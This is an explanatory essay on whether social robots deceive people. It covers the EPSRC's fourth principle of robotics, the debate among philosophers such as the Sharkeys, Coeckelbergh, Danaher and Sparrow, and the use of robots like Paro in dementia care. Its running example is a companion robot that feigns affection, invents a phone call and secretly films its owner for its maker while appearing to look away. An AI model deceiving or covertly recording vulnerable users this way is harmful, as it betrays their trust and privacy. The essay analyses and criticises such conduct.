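# Deception by social robots and the EPSRC principle against it

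## What does the EPSRC rule against deceptive robots say, and why was it written?

Social robots are physical machines designed to interact with people socially. Some hold conversations, and others react to touch much as a pet or a person would. *Social Robots and Society* points out that they need not look like the robots of science fiction. Designers give many of them outward signs of emotion, and people often respond as if the emotion were real. Roboticists and philosophers have argued since the early 2000s about whether this deceives people and whether it wrongs anyone. In 2010 two British research councils convened a group of experts, who tried to settle part of the matter with a short rule. It is the fourth of their five "principles of robotics" and is called Principle 4 here.

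The standard example in the debate is Paro, a furry robot shaped like a baby seal. It responds when people handle it, and care staff use it as therapy for older people, including people with dementia. According to *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2020), Paro's makers wanted an object that would remind people of a pet and relieve stress, and did not set out to convince anyone that it was a real seal.

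People respond to such objects because of anthropomorphism, the human tendency to attribute human traits, such as feelings and intentions, to non-human things. It takes very little to trigger it. In a well-known 1944 experiment, psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers described the shapes as living beings, mostly as persons. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed that three things determine when people anthropomorphise. The first is knowledge. People know far more about humans than about anything else, and they fall back on that knowledge when something looks or sounds human. Eyes or a voice can be enough, as Epley explains in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. The second is the wish to understand and explain what a thing is doing, and the third is the desire for company.

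The desire for company matters most here, since makers offer companion robots to people who may lack it. A 2026 paper on human–robot interaction, *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, reviews experiments in which people who felt more cut off from others described pets as more thoughtful, considerate and sympathetic, and in which reminding people of their social ties reduced their tendency to anthropomorphise. Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. In a sample of 217 adults, *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* found that lonelier people anthropomorphised somewhat more at the time of the survey (a standardised coefficient of 0.21, where zero means no association). But people with more social ties also scored higher on anthropomorphism overall (0.29), which the researchers had not expected. Loneliness therefore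 seems to be only one of the reasons people see a mind in a machine.

### How the principles came about

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) fund research in the United Kingdom with public money. In late September 2010 they brought about 25 people to a hotel in the New Forest, in southern England, to discuss the ethical, legal and social questions that robots raise. According to the roboticist Alan Winfield (2010), in *Can robots be Three Laws safe?*, the group had a core of robotics and AI researchers, joined by academics from psychology, law, philosophy and art history.

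Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalled that the funders feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and that the participants heard this described as a severe threat to the economy. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, was one of the drafters. By her account, nobody had asked the group for a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time and spent much of the last day writing one.

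The EPSRC principles began as three "laws for roboticists" that Lilian Edwards, a technology lawyer, scribbled on the back of an envelope. According to *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists* (Edwards, 2010), a small group including Winfield and Bryson then worked on them and added two more, on transparency and on attributing responsibility. The transparency rule became Principle 4. The worry behind it, Edwards wrote, was that robots could increasingly "deceive the unwary", such as dementia patients, into believing that they were alive. Robots could also change how people behave. For example, a child might attend to a robot dog, which needs only an occasional charge, while the real dog starves.

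The envelope laws were a reply to Isaac Asimov, whose 1942 story *Runaround* gave robots three laws. A robot must not harm humans or let them come to harm, must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, reject these laws as a model for real rules. They argue that no robot could know all the ways a person might come to harm, and that it makes no sense to address robots as if they were people when humans design and use them. Their principles therefore address designers, sellers and users, so only a person or a company, not a robot, can break Principle 4, the rule against deception.

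The other four principles are that nobody should design robots as weapons except for national security, that humans remain responsible for making sure robots comply with the law, including privacy law, that manufacturers should make robots safe and secure, and that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group circulated a draft among British roboticists in February 2011, took it to a European robotics meeting in April, and had it online by early May. Winfield (2011), on the blog page headed *Machine intelligence*, called the wording "a negotiated compromise" and admitted he was not wholly happy with some of the details, and Bryson knew of no drafter who was wholly happy with them. Five years later, a workshop in Sheffield reviewed the text. Prescott and Szollosy (2017), in *Ethical principles of robotics*, report that the participants voted on fourteen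 possible amendments and additions, and agreed unanimously that the principles needed amending "through a thorough and inclusive process". The journal *Connection Science* nevertheless printed the original text in a 2017 special issue, with minor corrections of grammar and consistency, alongside commentaries from the workshop. Most of the published criticism of Principle 4's wording comes from that issue.

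### The two versions of Principle 4

The drafters wrote each principle twice, in semi-legal language and in a looser form for the general public. Principle 4 breaks down as follows.

| Part of the rule | Semi-legal version | General-audience version |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of fact | "Robots are manufactured artefacts" | "Robots are manufactured artefacts" |
| Prohibition | "They should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" | "the illusion of emotions and intent should not be used to exploit vulnerable users" |
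| Positive duty | "their machine nature should be transparent" | None |

Both versions prohibit using deception or illusion to exploit someone, but neither stops a designer from making a robot look sad or pleased. The drafters' commentary supports this, as Boden and colleagues call it permissible, and sometimes even desirable, for a robot to give the impression of real intelligence. They also count among the great promises of robotics the comfort and companionship that robot toys could bring to people who can't keep a pet. On this reading, a company that sells Paro to a care home at a fair price and describes it honestly does not violate the principle.

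The two versions give different results in harder cases. A care company might buy an innocently designed robot and then tell a confused resident that the robot will be heartbroken if the family cancels the contract. The public version prohibits this because the company has used the illusion of emotion to exploit the resident, but the semi-legal version does not, because the company has designed nothing. A manufacturer might also build a toy to look as if it cannot record, in order to collect a child's secrets. The semi-legal version fits this case better, since the false impression is not about emotions or intent.

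The public version also omits transparency, the broadest demand in the principle. The semi-legal text requires robots in general to be transparent, whoever their users are, and in the commentary the drafters extend this duty to "anyone who owns or interacts with a robot".

The drafters give the example of someone who becomes attached to a robot toy. The manufacturer then claims that the toy has needs or desires, and the owner or the owner's family pays to meet them. The harm comes from the seller using the attachment to make money. The attachment alone costs nobody anything, though a buyer who felt nothing for the toy would probably ignore the claim.

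To protect people, the drafters proposed a guaranteed way to "lift the curtain", an allusion to *The Wizard of Oz*, in which the wizard turns out to be an ordinary man working a machine behind a curtain. They thought anyone should be able to find out what a robot really is, and perhaps what its makers really built it to do. The robot could still maintain the illusion for people who don't check. This protects a parent who checks a toy before buying it more than a person with dementia who would never think of checking, the user Edwards had worried about in 2010.

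The drafters describe this as the hardest of the five rules to express clearly and say that they debated its phrasing at length. They leave open how to put it into practice, with bar-codes and a public register among the possibilities.

### Criticisms of the wording

The bluntest criticism came from Emily Collins, a researcher at the University of Sheffield. In *Vulnerable users*, Collins (2017) split the semi-legal text into its prohibition and its demand for transparency, and argued that both are fundamentally flawed because the drafters never defined "deceptive", "vulnerable" or "machine nature". Collins concluded that the whole principle is misleading. The definitions are indeed missing, but their absence weakens the principle more for some terms than for others.

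"Machine nature" is the easiest term to clarify. The commentary's passage about lifting the curtain already supplies most of a definition, covering both the fact that the robot is a machine and the purpose for which someone made it. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2017), in *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, took the phrase to mean only that nobody should present a robot as something else, such as a living being. A toy with an obvious battery compartment would pass under Müller's reading, but it could fail under the fuller one if its owner had no way of learning that the manufacturer built it to sell upgrades. Adding a sentence to the rule would settle which reading the drafters want.

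The word "vulnerable" needs a clearer definition. The drafters seem to have had several groups in mind. Edwards mentioned dementia patients, Winfield spoke of robots "designed to work with children or vulnerable people", and the toy in the commentary could belong to anyone whose home or health rules out a pet. A list of such groups would leave people out. Carli and Najjar (2023) argue in *Reconsidering Deception in Social Robotics* that humans in general are prone to anthropomorphism and to attachment to inanimate objects, so trying to eliminate deception altogether may be pointless. If they are right about human nature, vulnerability is better understood as a matter of degree and circumstance. A recently widowed person of sound mind might be easier to exploit than a child with many friends. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* cites research in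 which lonelier older viewers of television shopping were more likely to form one-sided bonds with the presenters. A definition based on how easily a seller could exploit a person's attachment would fit the drafters' example better than one based on age or diagnosis.

Defining "deceptive" will be difficult and will mean taking a side, because the people who would use the definition disagree about what counts as deception. Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, notes that the philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow consider any use of a robot as a companion deceptive, on the grounds that a robot can never be a genuine social partner. Someone who held that view could cite Principle 4 against every companion robot for vulnerable people, but would have to treat the companionship itself as exploitation. By contrast, Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and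 deception*, doubt that robots such as Paro deceive anyone, and Tom Sorell was one of the fourteen signatories of the principles. Sharkey and Sharkey, who think such robots do deceive, call the principle "a step in the right direction" that still needs an account of what deception is and when it is wrong.

Müller criticises the structure of the principles. The first four each join a factual statement to a rule about what people should do. Müller leaves aside whether this form serves its purpose, but complains that the fact in Principle 2 is only loosely related to the demands that follow. One could say the same of Principle 4. Novels and dolls are also manufactured artefacts, and nothing about exploitation follows from that. The opening fact is more relevant to the demand for transparency, because it indicates what users are entitled to know.

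Müller worries mainly that the drafters mixed legal obligations with ethical demands. A designer may mistake a legal requirement for optional advice and overlook demands that go further than the law. Müller writes that deceiving people is usually unethical but not illegal, though the law does forbid deception for financial gain, as in selling a product. That plausibly covers the drafters' own example of a manufacturer who invents needs for a toy in order to charge for them, which may already break consumer law. Passing a robot off as a living being was not in itself illegal, and Müller expected it to be rare, given the state of robot hardware.

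Edwards had answered a version of this objection in 2010, when a reader of her blog asked why existing law was not enough. She conceded that her three laws added nothing to it and said that the two later ones added "a little". She explained that the aim was to guide designers and users and, above all, to reassure the public. That is a fair account of the document's purpose, but it does not help a designer who wants to know which parts are compulsory, and sharper definitions would not help either. To make that clear, a revised text would have to state the existing law of a particular country and list the further ethical demands separately, as Müller recommends.

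Müller also wondered why the drafters singled out deception about a robot's nature when there are so many other kinds, such as false advertising. One reason, by Bryson's account, is that the academics at the retreat agreed, with "striking unanimity", that the greatest moral hazard of robots lay in their charisma and in people's eagerness to identify with them, because the resulting confusion would let companies and governments manipulate the public. Edwards still came to want a wider rule. In *I spy, with my little sensor*, Schafer and Edwards (2017) accept that misleading vulnerable users about what a robot is raises a serious ethical issue, but point to other features of robots that mislead people, sometimes unintentionally.

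Bryson's explanation of the transparency rule also shows a gap between the purpose of Principle 4 and its wording. She says the rule should keep people from investing too much in their machines, and imagines an owner who hires a house sitter so that the robot will not be lonely. The prohibition in Principle 4 does not apply to this case because nobody is exploiting the owner. The public version consists of little besides that prohibition, so only the semi-legal version covers the case, through its demand for transparency.

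Bryson responds to two objections from other roboticists. Some say their robots must deceive people to work, for instance to make a depressed person feel less lonely. Bryson doubts this, because people become emotionally engaged with fictional characters and with objects that plainly have no mind. She thinks experiments could test the claim. If they showed that deception was necessary, researchers could weigh its harms against its benefits. Others object that the principle rules out robots that are more than ordinary machines. Bryson replies that robots will always be human creations, and that if AI ever changed what it means to be a machine, telling users about the change would still satisfy the rule.

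The reply works for the rule itself, which people can accept without holding any particular theory of mind. It works less well for the commentary, in which the drafters contrast the impression a robot gives with "real intelligence". Prescott objects that scientists still dispute what intelligence and emotion are, so there is no basis for ruling out in advance that machines can have them. Winfield, one of the drafters, expressed similar doubts within a month of announcing the principles. He argued on the same blog that people judge intelligence in humans and animals by behaviour alone, and concluded that machine intelligence is "not fake, it's real". The drafters could delete the contrast from the commentary without reducing the protection for users.

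Prescott also objects to the drafters' assumption that people who can see what a robot is will treat it accordingly, which Prescott thinks could easily be wrong. Heider and Simmel's viewers knew that they were watching shapes. Owners of the Tamagotchi, a crudely animated digital pet on a small screen, felt a strong urge to look after it. Some Japanese owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo have mourned their machines. Prescott expects transparency to be one of many influences on how people behave towards robots, and says it may be naive to assume that it will be the decisive one. Even if Prescott is correct, the right to find out what a robot is keeps some value, because a family who can look up what a toy is may still refuse to pay for its invented needs. Only experiments can show how far this knowledge changes what an attached owner feels or does.

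## Is a robot deceiving someone when it seems to have feelings?

Principle 4 forbids deceptive design but does not define deception, and philosophers have offered at least four accounts of it. An example helps to compare them. An older woman lives with a companion robot that says "I missed you" when she comes home. Later it turns its eyes away from her, as a polite guest might, while a camera elsewhere in its body keeps filming. In the evening it falsely tells her that her daughter phoned.

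### Does deception need an intention?

Sorell and Draper's doubts about Principle 4, in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, rest on a strict definition of deception. Amanda and Noel Sharkey, in their reply, say that Sorell and Draper define it as intentionally creating a false belief. On that definition the robot seal Paro deceives nobody, since it can comfort people without anyone persuading them that it is real. Sorell and Draper also hold that deception in robotics is wrong only when the deceiver wants to manipulate someone for the deceiver's own benefit.

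This definition covers more than the seal example suggests. People very rarely mistake a robot for a real animal or person, and the woman in the example knows she lives with a machine. But if someone at the company wrote "I missed you" to make her think the robot had been lonely, the company intentionally created a false belief about the robot's feelings. The averted eyes are also deceptive if the designers wanted her to feel unobserved, and so is the phone call if a programmer had the robot invent cheerful news. If the eyes move only to make conversation more comfortable, or if the robot mixed up two callers, there is no deception under this definition, whatever she ends up believing. A manufacturer can nearly always claim an innocent aim, and outsiders will struggle to disprove it.

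The Sharkeys argue that a robot deceives people whenever its appearance and behaviour create the illusion that it feels or cares, even if its makers only meant to entertain. They call this emotional deception. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Sissela Bok, for whom lying requires an intention and deception does not. Someone who passes on false information in good faith isn't lying, but the listener still ends up with a false belief. Animals also deceive without planning to. The viceroy butterfly is edible, but it has the markings of the monarch, which birds recognise as inedible. The Sharkeys' human example comes from dementia care, where staff use ordinary baby dolls to stimulate memories and conversation. The makers designed the dolls as children's toys, yet many people with dementia believe theirs is a living infant, and they offer it food and would even let it have their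 bed for the night.

The viceroy butterfly has kept its markings because they fool birds. The doll looks like a baby because children like dolls that look like babies, not because an adult with dementia might mistake it for one. If an object deceived people whenever its appearance led them to a false belief, a coat on a door would deceive anyone who took it for a burglar in the dark. As it stands, the Sharkeys' account does not separate deception from ordinary error.

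A false impression could count as deception only when it helps to explain why a feature exists or why someone keeps using it. This test would not require conscious intention. Suppose a company tries out several greetings and keeps "I missed you" because customers who believe it renew their contracts. The company would be deceiving those customers, even if nobody there had ever thought about what they believe. A doll in a toy shop would deceive nobody, but a care home that handed it out because residents take it for a baby would be using it to deceive them. The Sharkeys may not need this test, since they judge a deception by its likely effects on people and society, whatever anyone's motives. Principle 4 does need something like it, because designers cannot be held responsible for every mistake a user might make.

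On the Sharkeys' account, whether a robot deceives also depends on who is listening. Many adults would hear "I missed you" as a pleasantry, but *Social Robots for People with Dementia* (Wang et al., 2025) warns that people with dementia may assume a robot is a real being with its own goals, beliefs and feelings. So the greeting deceives the woman only if she believes it, and the averted eyes deceive her only if she thinks nothing is recording her. The report of the phone call deceives her even if a software fault produced it.

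### Emotional robots as a performance

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, doubts that "deception" is a useful word for most of this. His *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2012) divides the charge into three claims: that emotional robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are unreal, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not.

He rejects the claim about intention because intention requires consciousness, which current robots lack. Designers do have intentions, but they usually want people to communicate easily with the robot. Even a deliberate illusion can be harmless. For example, nobody objects to showing young children films in which bears talk and express emotions.

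The claim that a robot's emotions are unreal could mean that they have an artificial origin. Coeckelbergh accepts that they do, but asks why this should matter to someone who enjoys the exchange, when most of us happily respond to characters in films and games. The claim could also mean that the emotions do not express an inner self. Coeckelbergh answers that the idea of a true inner self is fairly recent and Western, and that Buddhist and Taoist thought does without it, so critics cannot simply assume that humans have one and then complain that robots lack it. This answer seems too quick, because someone can object to a robot saying "I missed you" without having a theory of the self. They need only the ordinary belief that a person who says those words usually feels something and that the robot feels nothing.

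Coeckelbergh answers the claim about pretending with phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies how things appear in experience. Robert and Linda Sparrow had written that people have a duty "to see the world as it is". Coeckelbergh replies that nobody has access to a world apart from how it appears. The same robot can appear as a machine in a laboratory and as a companion at home, and he sees no obvious reason to call only the first appearance real. He adds that philosophers risk being paternalistic when they tell contented users that their experience is an illusion. Whatever its merits for companionship, this argument cannot extend to the camera. The robot is recording even if it appears not to be watching, and the woman would surely want to know that.

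Even so, he advises that designers who want people to trust their robots should, for now, avoid building ones that provoke accusations of deception.

Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares social robots to stage magic. The comparison comes from Bruce Tognazzini, a software designer who had worked at Apple. He wrote in 1993 that a magic act contains two realities, the magician's and the spectators'. Tognazzini thought illusions acceptable as long as people know, outside the theatre, that they have watched a trick. Applied to robots, this means a willing suspension of disbelief, in which a person treats a robot as alive while knowing that it is not.

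Coeckelbergh finds Tognazzini's view attractive but wants to drop the contrast between real and illusory events. In his account, the designer, the machine and the user jointly create a performance, and the user shares responsibility for it. He thinks people should ask whether the performance and its consequences are good for those involved. When the woman answers "I missed you too", she is playing her part. If she later rings her daughter and learns that there was no call, the performance breaks down. The filming belongs to a different performance, in which a company collects data, and she never agreed to take part in it.

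The Sharkeys accept the comparison for people who know something about robots and can enjoy the show and look for clues to how it works. Very young children, older people with cognitive limitations and others who know little about robots may not realise that there is a show. This is a serious problem for the idea of joint performance, because people can hardly share responsibility for a performance they do not know they are in. Coeckelbergh himself asks whether it is good for older people with limited cognitive abilities to become involved in a robot's performance of care. A good answer would have to consider whether they know what the robot is, which brings back the distinction between reality and illusion that he hoped to avoid.

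### Danaher's three kinds of deception

John Danaher, a philosopher at NUI Galway, keeps the word "deception" but applies it selectively. Standard philosophical definitions refer to what the deceiver intends and believes, and Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, finds them confusing for robots, since people disagree about whether robots have intentions and beliefs at all. He builds on an account of conversation by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, in which speakers deceive by breaking the norms of a conversation to serve some ulterior end. They can do this even with a true statement, for example by distracting a listener with an irrelevant fact. Danaher extends the account to appearance and behaviour. A robot deceives someone when:

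- it uses a signal, such as a statement or a humanlike gesture;
- the signal violates the expectations people normally have of such signals, usually because it is false or misleading; and
- this serves an ulterior end, which may be the robot's own or that of a third party, such as its manufacturer.

The condition about an ulterior end separates deception from error. A robot that reports a phone call because of a fault serves nobody's end, so it has not deceived the woman. The condition doesn't require a conscious deceiver, since even a simple algorithm works towards an output. But a company's aims often lie behind the robot's, so Danaher recommends always asking whose motives its signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Roxane falls in love with a man whose letters someone else writes.

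He then sorts robotic deception by what the signal is about.

| Type | What the robot does | In the example | Danaher's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| External state deception | Misleads someone about the world outside itself | "Your daughter phoned" | The same rules apply as to a human |
| Superficial state deception | Signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks | "I missed you" | Usually not deception at all |
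| Hidden state deception | Conceals a capacity or inner state that it has | Filming with its eyes averted | The most worrying type, and often a betrayal |

The invented phone call is therefore as wrong as it would be from a human carer. If a carer could justify it as a kindness, so could whoever programmed the robot. Critics often treat the other two types of deception as one problem, which they call "dishonest anthropomorphism", but either can occur alone. For example, a robot that cannot see may seem to look at someone, and one with working eyes may turn them away while a second camera records.

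### Is behaviour enough?

Danaher is lenient towards a robot that says "I missed you" because of a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. According to this theory, a robot's behaviour is sufficient evidence for deciding how we ought to treat it. If a robot consistently behaves as though it cares about someone, that person is entitled to respond as if it does, without checking for an inner state as well. The theory is a claim about evidence, not about what feelings are or whether they are more than behaviour.

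Danaher's main argument is that people already rely on behaviour to judge each other's feelings. He knows his love for his partner from the inside, but she can judge it only by what he says and does. He then argues that other kinds of evidence should not override behaviour. Some people lack much of the usual brain tissue yet behave much like anyone else, and nobody concludes from a scan that their feelings are false. Even if such a person had no brain tissue at all, he thinks we would find it hard to dismiss their behaviour. Since we are unsure whether brains and biology matter morally, he would rather grant moral status to too many beings than too few.

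The theory does not require anyone to believe whatever a robot says, because Danaher also asks whether its behaviour is complete and consistent. Painted eyes are no evidence that a robot can see. A gaze that follows people around the room and an ability to describe their clothes would be better evidence. To test "I missed you", one could check whether the robot behaves differently while the woman is out and whether it greets the postman in the same words. In Danaher's view, a robot that shows only some of the behaviour of affection has incomplete or unsophisticated affection, not false affection. A robot that says it feels affection and then acts against the woman's interests is inconsistent, and may be a "false friend".

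Given these tests, Danaher disagrees with the Sharkeys less than his conclusion suggests. If the robot only plays a recorded greeting whenever the front door opens, its behaviour gives the woman little reason to think it loves her. If she thinks so anyway, both sides can agree that she has a false impression. They differ over whether to call this deception and what to say about a robot whose behaviour passes every test.

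Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with machines, would say that even this robot is faking. Danaher quotes her as allowing that simulated thinking may be thinking, but insisting that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". He replies that there is no inner state anyone could inspect to prove her right. They could both be correct, because her claim is about what robots have and his is about what people are entitled to believe. A robot might feel nothing and still behave so convincingly that its owner was justified in believing that it cared, just as a perfect forgery gives its buyer good grounds for a false belief. So ethical behaviourism can excuse the woman for believing the robot, but it cannot by itself show that the robot did not deceive her.

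The most detailed criticism concerns the evidence itself. *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (Smids, 2020) responds to an earlier statement of the theory, which was about moral status, meaning whether a being's own interests limit how we may treat it. *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (Danaher, 2019) argued that a robot can have significant moral status if it is "roughly performatively equivalent" to a being that already has it, that is, if the two behave in much the same way.

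Smids argues that when people judge from behaviour that an animal feels pain, they infer the best explanation of what they see. If someone kicks a dog and it screams and shrinks away, the best explanation is that it is in pain. A robot dog might do exactly the same, but its designers could have built it to imitate a dog in pain. This is by far the likelier explanation, because nobody currently knows how to build a robot that feels pain, and real pain would add nothing to its outward behaviour. Biology supports the same distinction, because real dogs have nerves similar to those of humans and share an evolutionary history with them. Smids concludes that it makes no sense to ignore what we know about how a robot works and why someone made it, but does not claim that no robot could ever feel anything.

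This objection seems right for today's robots, and it also weakens the comparison with people who lack brain tissue. A robot's "I missed you" can be explained by its design rather than by feelings, but nobody designed those people to act as if they had feelings. Smids adds that most people already reason this way, since they respond warmly to Paro or Aibo but still tell researchers that it has no real emotions when asked.

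Danaher's theory would be more plausible for a robot whose behaviour its makers could not explain so easily. Smids concedes that a machine may have to be self-aware to act exactly as if it were, though he doubts it. Other critics think behaviour is the wrong thing to look at. *Social Robots and Society* contrasts Danaher's view with that of Carissa Véliz, who regards machines as "moral zombies", with no consciousness or feelings and therefore no moral status, however they behave. Henry Shevlin proposes comparing how robots and animals think, an approach that Danaher discusses in *What Matters for Moral Status* as a rival to his own.

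### Hidden recording as betrayal

Danaher judges the averted eyes much more harshly than the greeting, because they violate what people expect when someone looks away and hide the fact that the robot is recording. He uses the philosopher Avishai Margalit's account of betrayal to explain what is worst about this, which he thinks we would miss if we asked only whether the recording serves some greater good.

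Margalit distinguishes thin relations from thick ones. A purchase is a thin relation, with limited duties that a contract can spell out. Family and friends have thick relations, which depend on a sense of belonging and on shared memories and meaning, and they owe each other loyalty. Betrayal gives the betrayed person good reason to reconsider what the relation meant, and it typically involves a third party, as in an affair.

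Danaher argues that some people have thick relations with robots. Companies sell companion robots for this role, and a robot that shares someone's daily life and reacts to it can help create the memories and meaning such a relation needs. If the woman's robot secretly films her for its manufacturer, it works against her on behalf of a third party while acting as her friend. He calls this betrayal, and thinks a company could not easily excuse it by citing another benefit. A robot that constantly gave her false information about the outside world might betray her too.

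This argument depends on ethical behaviourism. A robot can betray a thick relation, such as friendship, only if it can have one, and its behaviour is the only evidence that it can. If "I missed you" is fake, so is the friendship, and on Danaher's reasoning the hidden camera becomes hard to distinguish from any other device that spies on its owner. He acknowledges the irony that people who regard all robot affection as deceptive cannot easily explain why this kind of spying is especially bad.

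Smids's objection would therefore seem to undermine the case against the camera as well. But people can suffer a special wrong in a relationship that was false from the start. A swindler who pretends to love a widow to get her savings never had a thick relation with her, and most people would think this worse than an ordinary theft because he faked one. The same applies to a company that sells a robot as a friend and uses the owner's trust to film her. Danaher mentions another way to protect her, through the duties of loyalty that lawyers and trustees already have by law. Lawmakers would have to extend those duties to companion robots, but would not first have to decide whether the robot had missed her.

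## When is it wrong to give older people robots that seem to care?

Philosophers disagree about what counts as deception, but the managers of a care home thinking of buying Paro still need to know whether a robot that seems fond of people would wrong or harm the residents. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks it usually would, even if it made them happier. Amanda and Noel Sharkey think the answer depends on the consequences. Others would allow some deception under conditions like those for the white lies carers already tell people with dementia.

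### Comfort that depends on a delusion

In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), Sparrow replies to people who hoped that robot pets could keep lonely older people company. Sony's publicity at the time called its robot dog Aibo "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Sparrow claims that robots feel nothing and won't for the foreseeable future. He argues that the worth of love or companionship depends on its object. For example, nobody thinks that romantic love for an animal improves a person's life, however much the person enjoys it. A robot cannot return affection, so he thinks the only feelings that suit it are those one might have for a car or a wristwatch. He also argues that people could love a robot as they love a real pet only if they believed it loved them back. Most owners know that they have bought a machine, so he concludes that the mistaken belief must be subconscious.

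Sparrow says we have a weak duty to ourselves to see the world accurately, and he thinks a robot pet owner who breaks this duty is foolish rather than unethical. He judges people who make robot pets or give them to others more harshly. He thinks someone who gives an ageing relative a robot dog as an amusement does nothing wrong, since the gift is comparable to a television or a spinning top. But if the giver hopes or foresees that the relative will treat it as a real pet, the giver wrongs the relative.

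Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, argue that most people want to be loved, not merely to believe that they are. They rely on the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives its users convincing but false experiences. In Sparrow's earlier version, the machine persuades bedridden grandparents that they are going to dances and skiing downhill, when they are lying in a drab room with little company. The grandparents would feel happier but would not have what they wanted. The Sparrows conclude that a robot harms people if it can make them happy only by deceiving them.

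The claim that comfort needs a false belief is the weakest part of Sparrow's argument. He thinks warm bodies and artificial fur might relax people as stroking an animal does, and that would not require them to believe anything. His appeal to subconscious beliefs is also hard to test, because an owner's denial could not count against it. His point about wanting to be loved is stronger, at least for people who have that wish and can tell whether it has come true. It is harder to apply to a woman with advanced dementia who no longer distinguishes between being loved and seeming to be loved. Her family could go by what she wanted earlier in life, but they would have to explain why that matters more than her distress now.

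The Sparrows would let older people judge through a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample of people question experts on both sides at length and then vote. The choice would have to include real alternatives, such as more expensive human care or shorter visits from human carers, because almost anyone would prefer a robot to nobody. The Sparrows expect voters to reject most care robots. Such a poll would be good evidence of what informed older people want, though few people with advanced dementia could take part.

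### Lost company and misplaced trust

The Sharkeys, who judge a deception by its effects, describe how believing that a robot cares about her could harm an older person. She might neglect other people for the robot or worry about its welfare. She might tell it things that its manufacturer then passes on, or give in when a company uses her attachment to sell her something. Her family might visit less because she seems to have company. The Sharkeys also worry that people who overestimate a robot's understanding will follow its bad advice or put it in charge of things it cannot handle.

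The best-supported part of this argument is that isolation is bad for people. The Sharkeys' *Granny and the robots* (2012) cites a study of 2,513 Japanese-American men, in which those who became less socially engaged between midlife and old age had a higher risk of dementia. It also cites a five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago, in which the lonelier ones were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. Early dementia can itself make people withdraw, so these studies may overstate the effect of isolation. Neither study involved robots.

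Sparrow and Sparrow give an economic reason to expect robots to worsen isolation. Staff accounted for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian homes for people with high care needs, so managers would be tempted to use robots to cut staff. Even a cleaning robot could do harm, because cleaners provide much of the human contact that some residents get. This objection is serious, but it has little to do with deception, because a cleaning robot can reduce human contact without seeming to care about anyone.

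Deception matters more when it hides a loss of human company. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026), an opinion piece, accepts that a robot dog may help someone with advanced dementia, but predicts that relatives will tell themselves "Grandma is happy with her robot Fido" and leave her alone with it. In that case the family's false belief causes the harm, and explaining the robot to the grandmother would not correct that belief.

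Judging by consequences can also favour robots. The Sharkeys quote a British parliamentary report in which a woman found her husband, a very private man, almost in tears in hospital. He had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. The nurse told her not to worry, as they would have changed the sheets. A robotic wheelchair that took him to the toilet on command would have spared him this without needing to seem fond of him.

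### The white lies of human carers

*Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, takes a position between these two. It deals with people who credit a robot with abilities it lacks, including older people who use conversational systems. Matthias sets four criteria for permissible deception, based on an analysis of autonomy, trust and how deceptive communication erodes that trust. He thinks that when a robot meets these criteria, deceiving the user may sometimes even be the right thing to do.

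Carers already deceive people with dementia in somewhat similar ways. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, describe a man whose wife became upset every time he said goodbye. He began telling her that he was going shopping, which reassured her that he would soon be back. Other carers persuade someone to get dressed by saying that the family is coming. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) gives the example of a person who asks where their dead parent is and is told "they'll come tomorrow".

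Ethicists who accept such lies usually restrict them. Dresser (2021), whom Wang and colleagues cite, says carers should try distraction first and lie outright only as a last resort, to protect the person from harm. In *The ethics of deception in caregiving* (2015), Abdool generally allows deception only when no plausible alternative offers a better ratio of benefit to harm, and asks caregivers to consider the patient's mental capacity and the risk of serious distrust. The principles in Santa Clara University's *Older Adults, Carebots, and Deceit* rule out manipulation altogether, which would include using a resident's attachment to a robot to sell her upgrades.

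These lies differ from a robot's apparent affection because the husband chose his lie for one person, could see how she took it and could stop. The makers of a robot cat decide in advance that it will meow for everyone, including a resident who thinks the meowing means it is hungry. The precedent therefore supports a nurse who gives the cat to a particular patient better than it supports the manufacturer. A home could reduce this difference by deciding for each resident whether to offer the cat, and by taking it away from anyone it upset.

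Abdool's condition about alternatives also suggests comparing robots with ordinary soft toys. If a soft toy comforts people as well as a robot does, the robot's greater realism needs another justification.

### Does the illusion do the therapeutic work?

Early trials could not show whether a robot's lifelike behaviour produced its benefits, because they compared robots with very different activities. Robinson and colleagues (2013) compared sessions with Paro to a care home's usual activities, such as bus trips, bingo and crafts. Loneliness scores fell significantly in the Paro group compared with the control group. Residents touched and talked to Paro more than to the home's living dog, and they talked more to each other when Paro was there. Paro's lifelike behaviour might explain these results, but so might having something new and soft to talk about.

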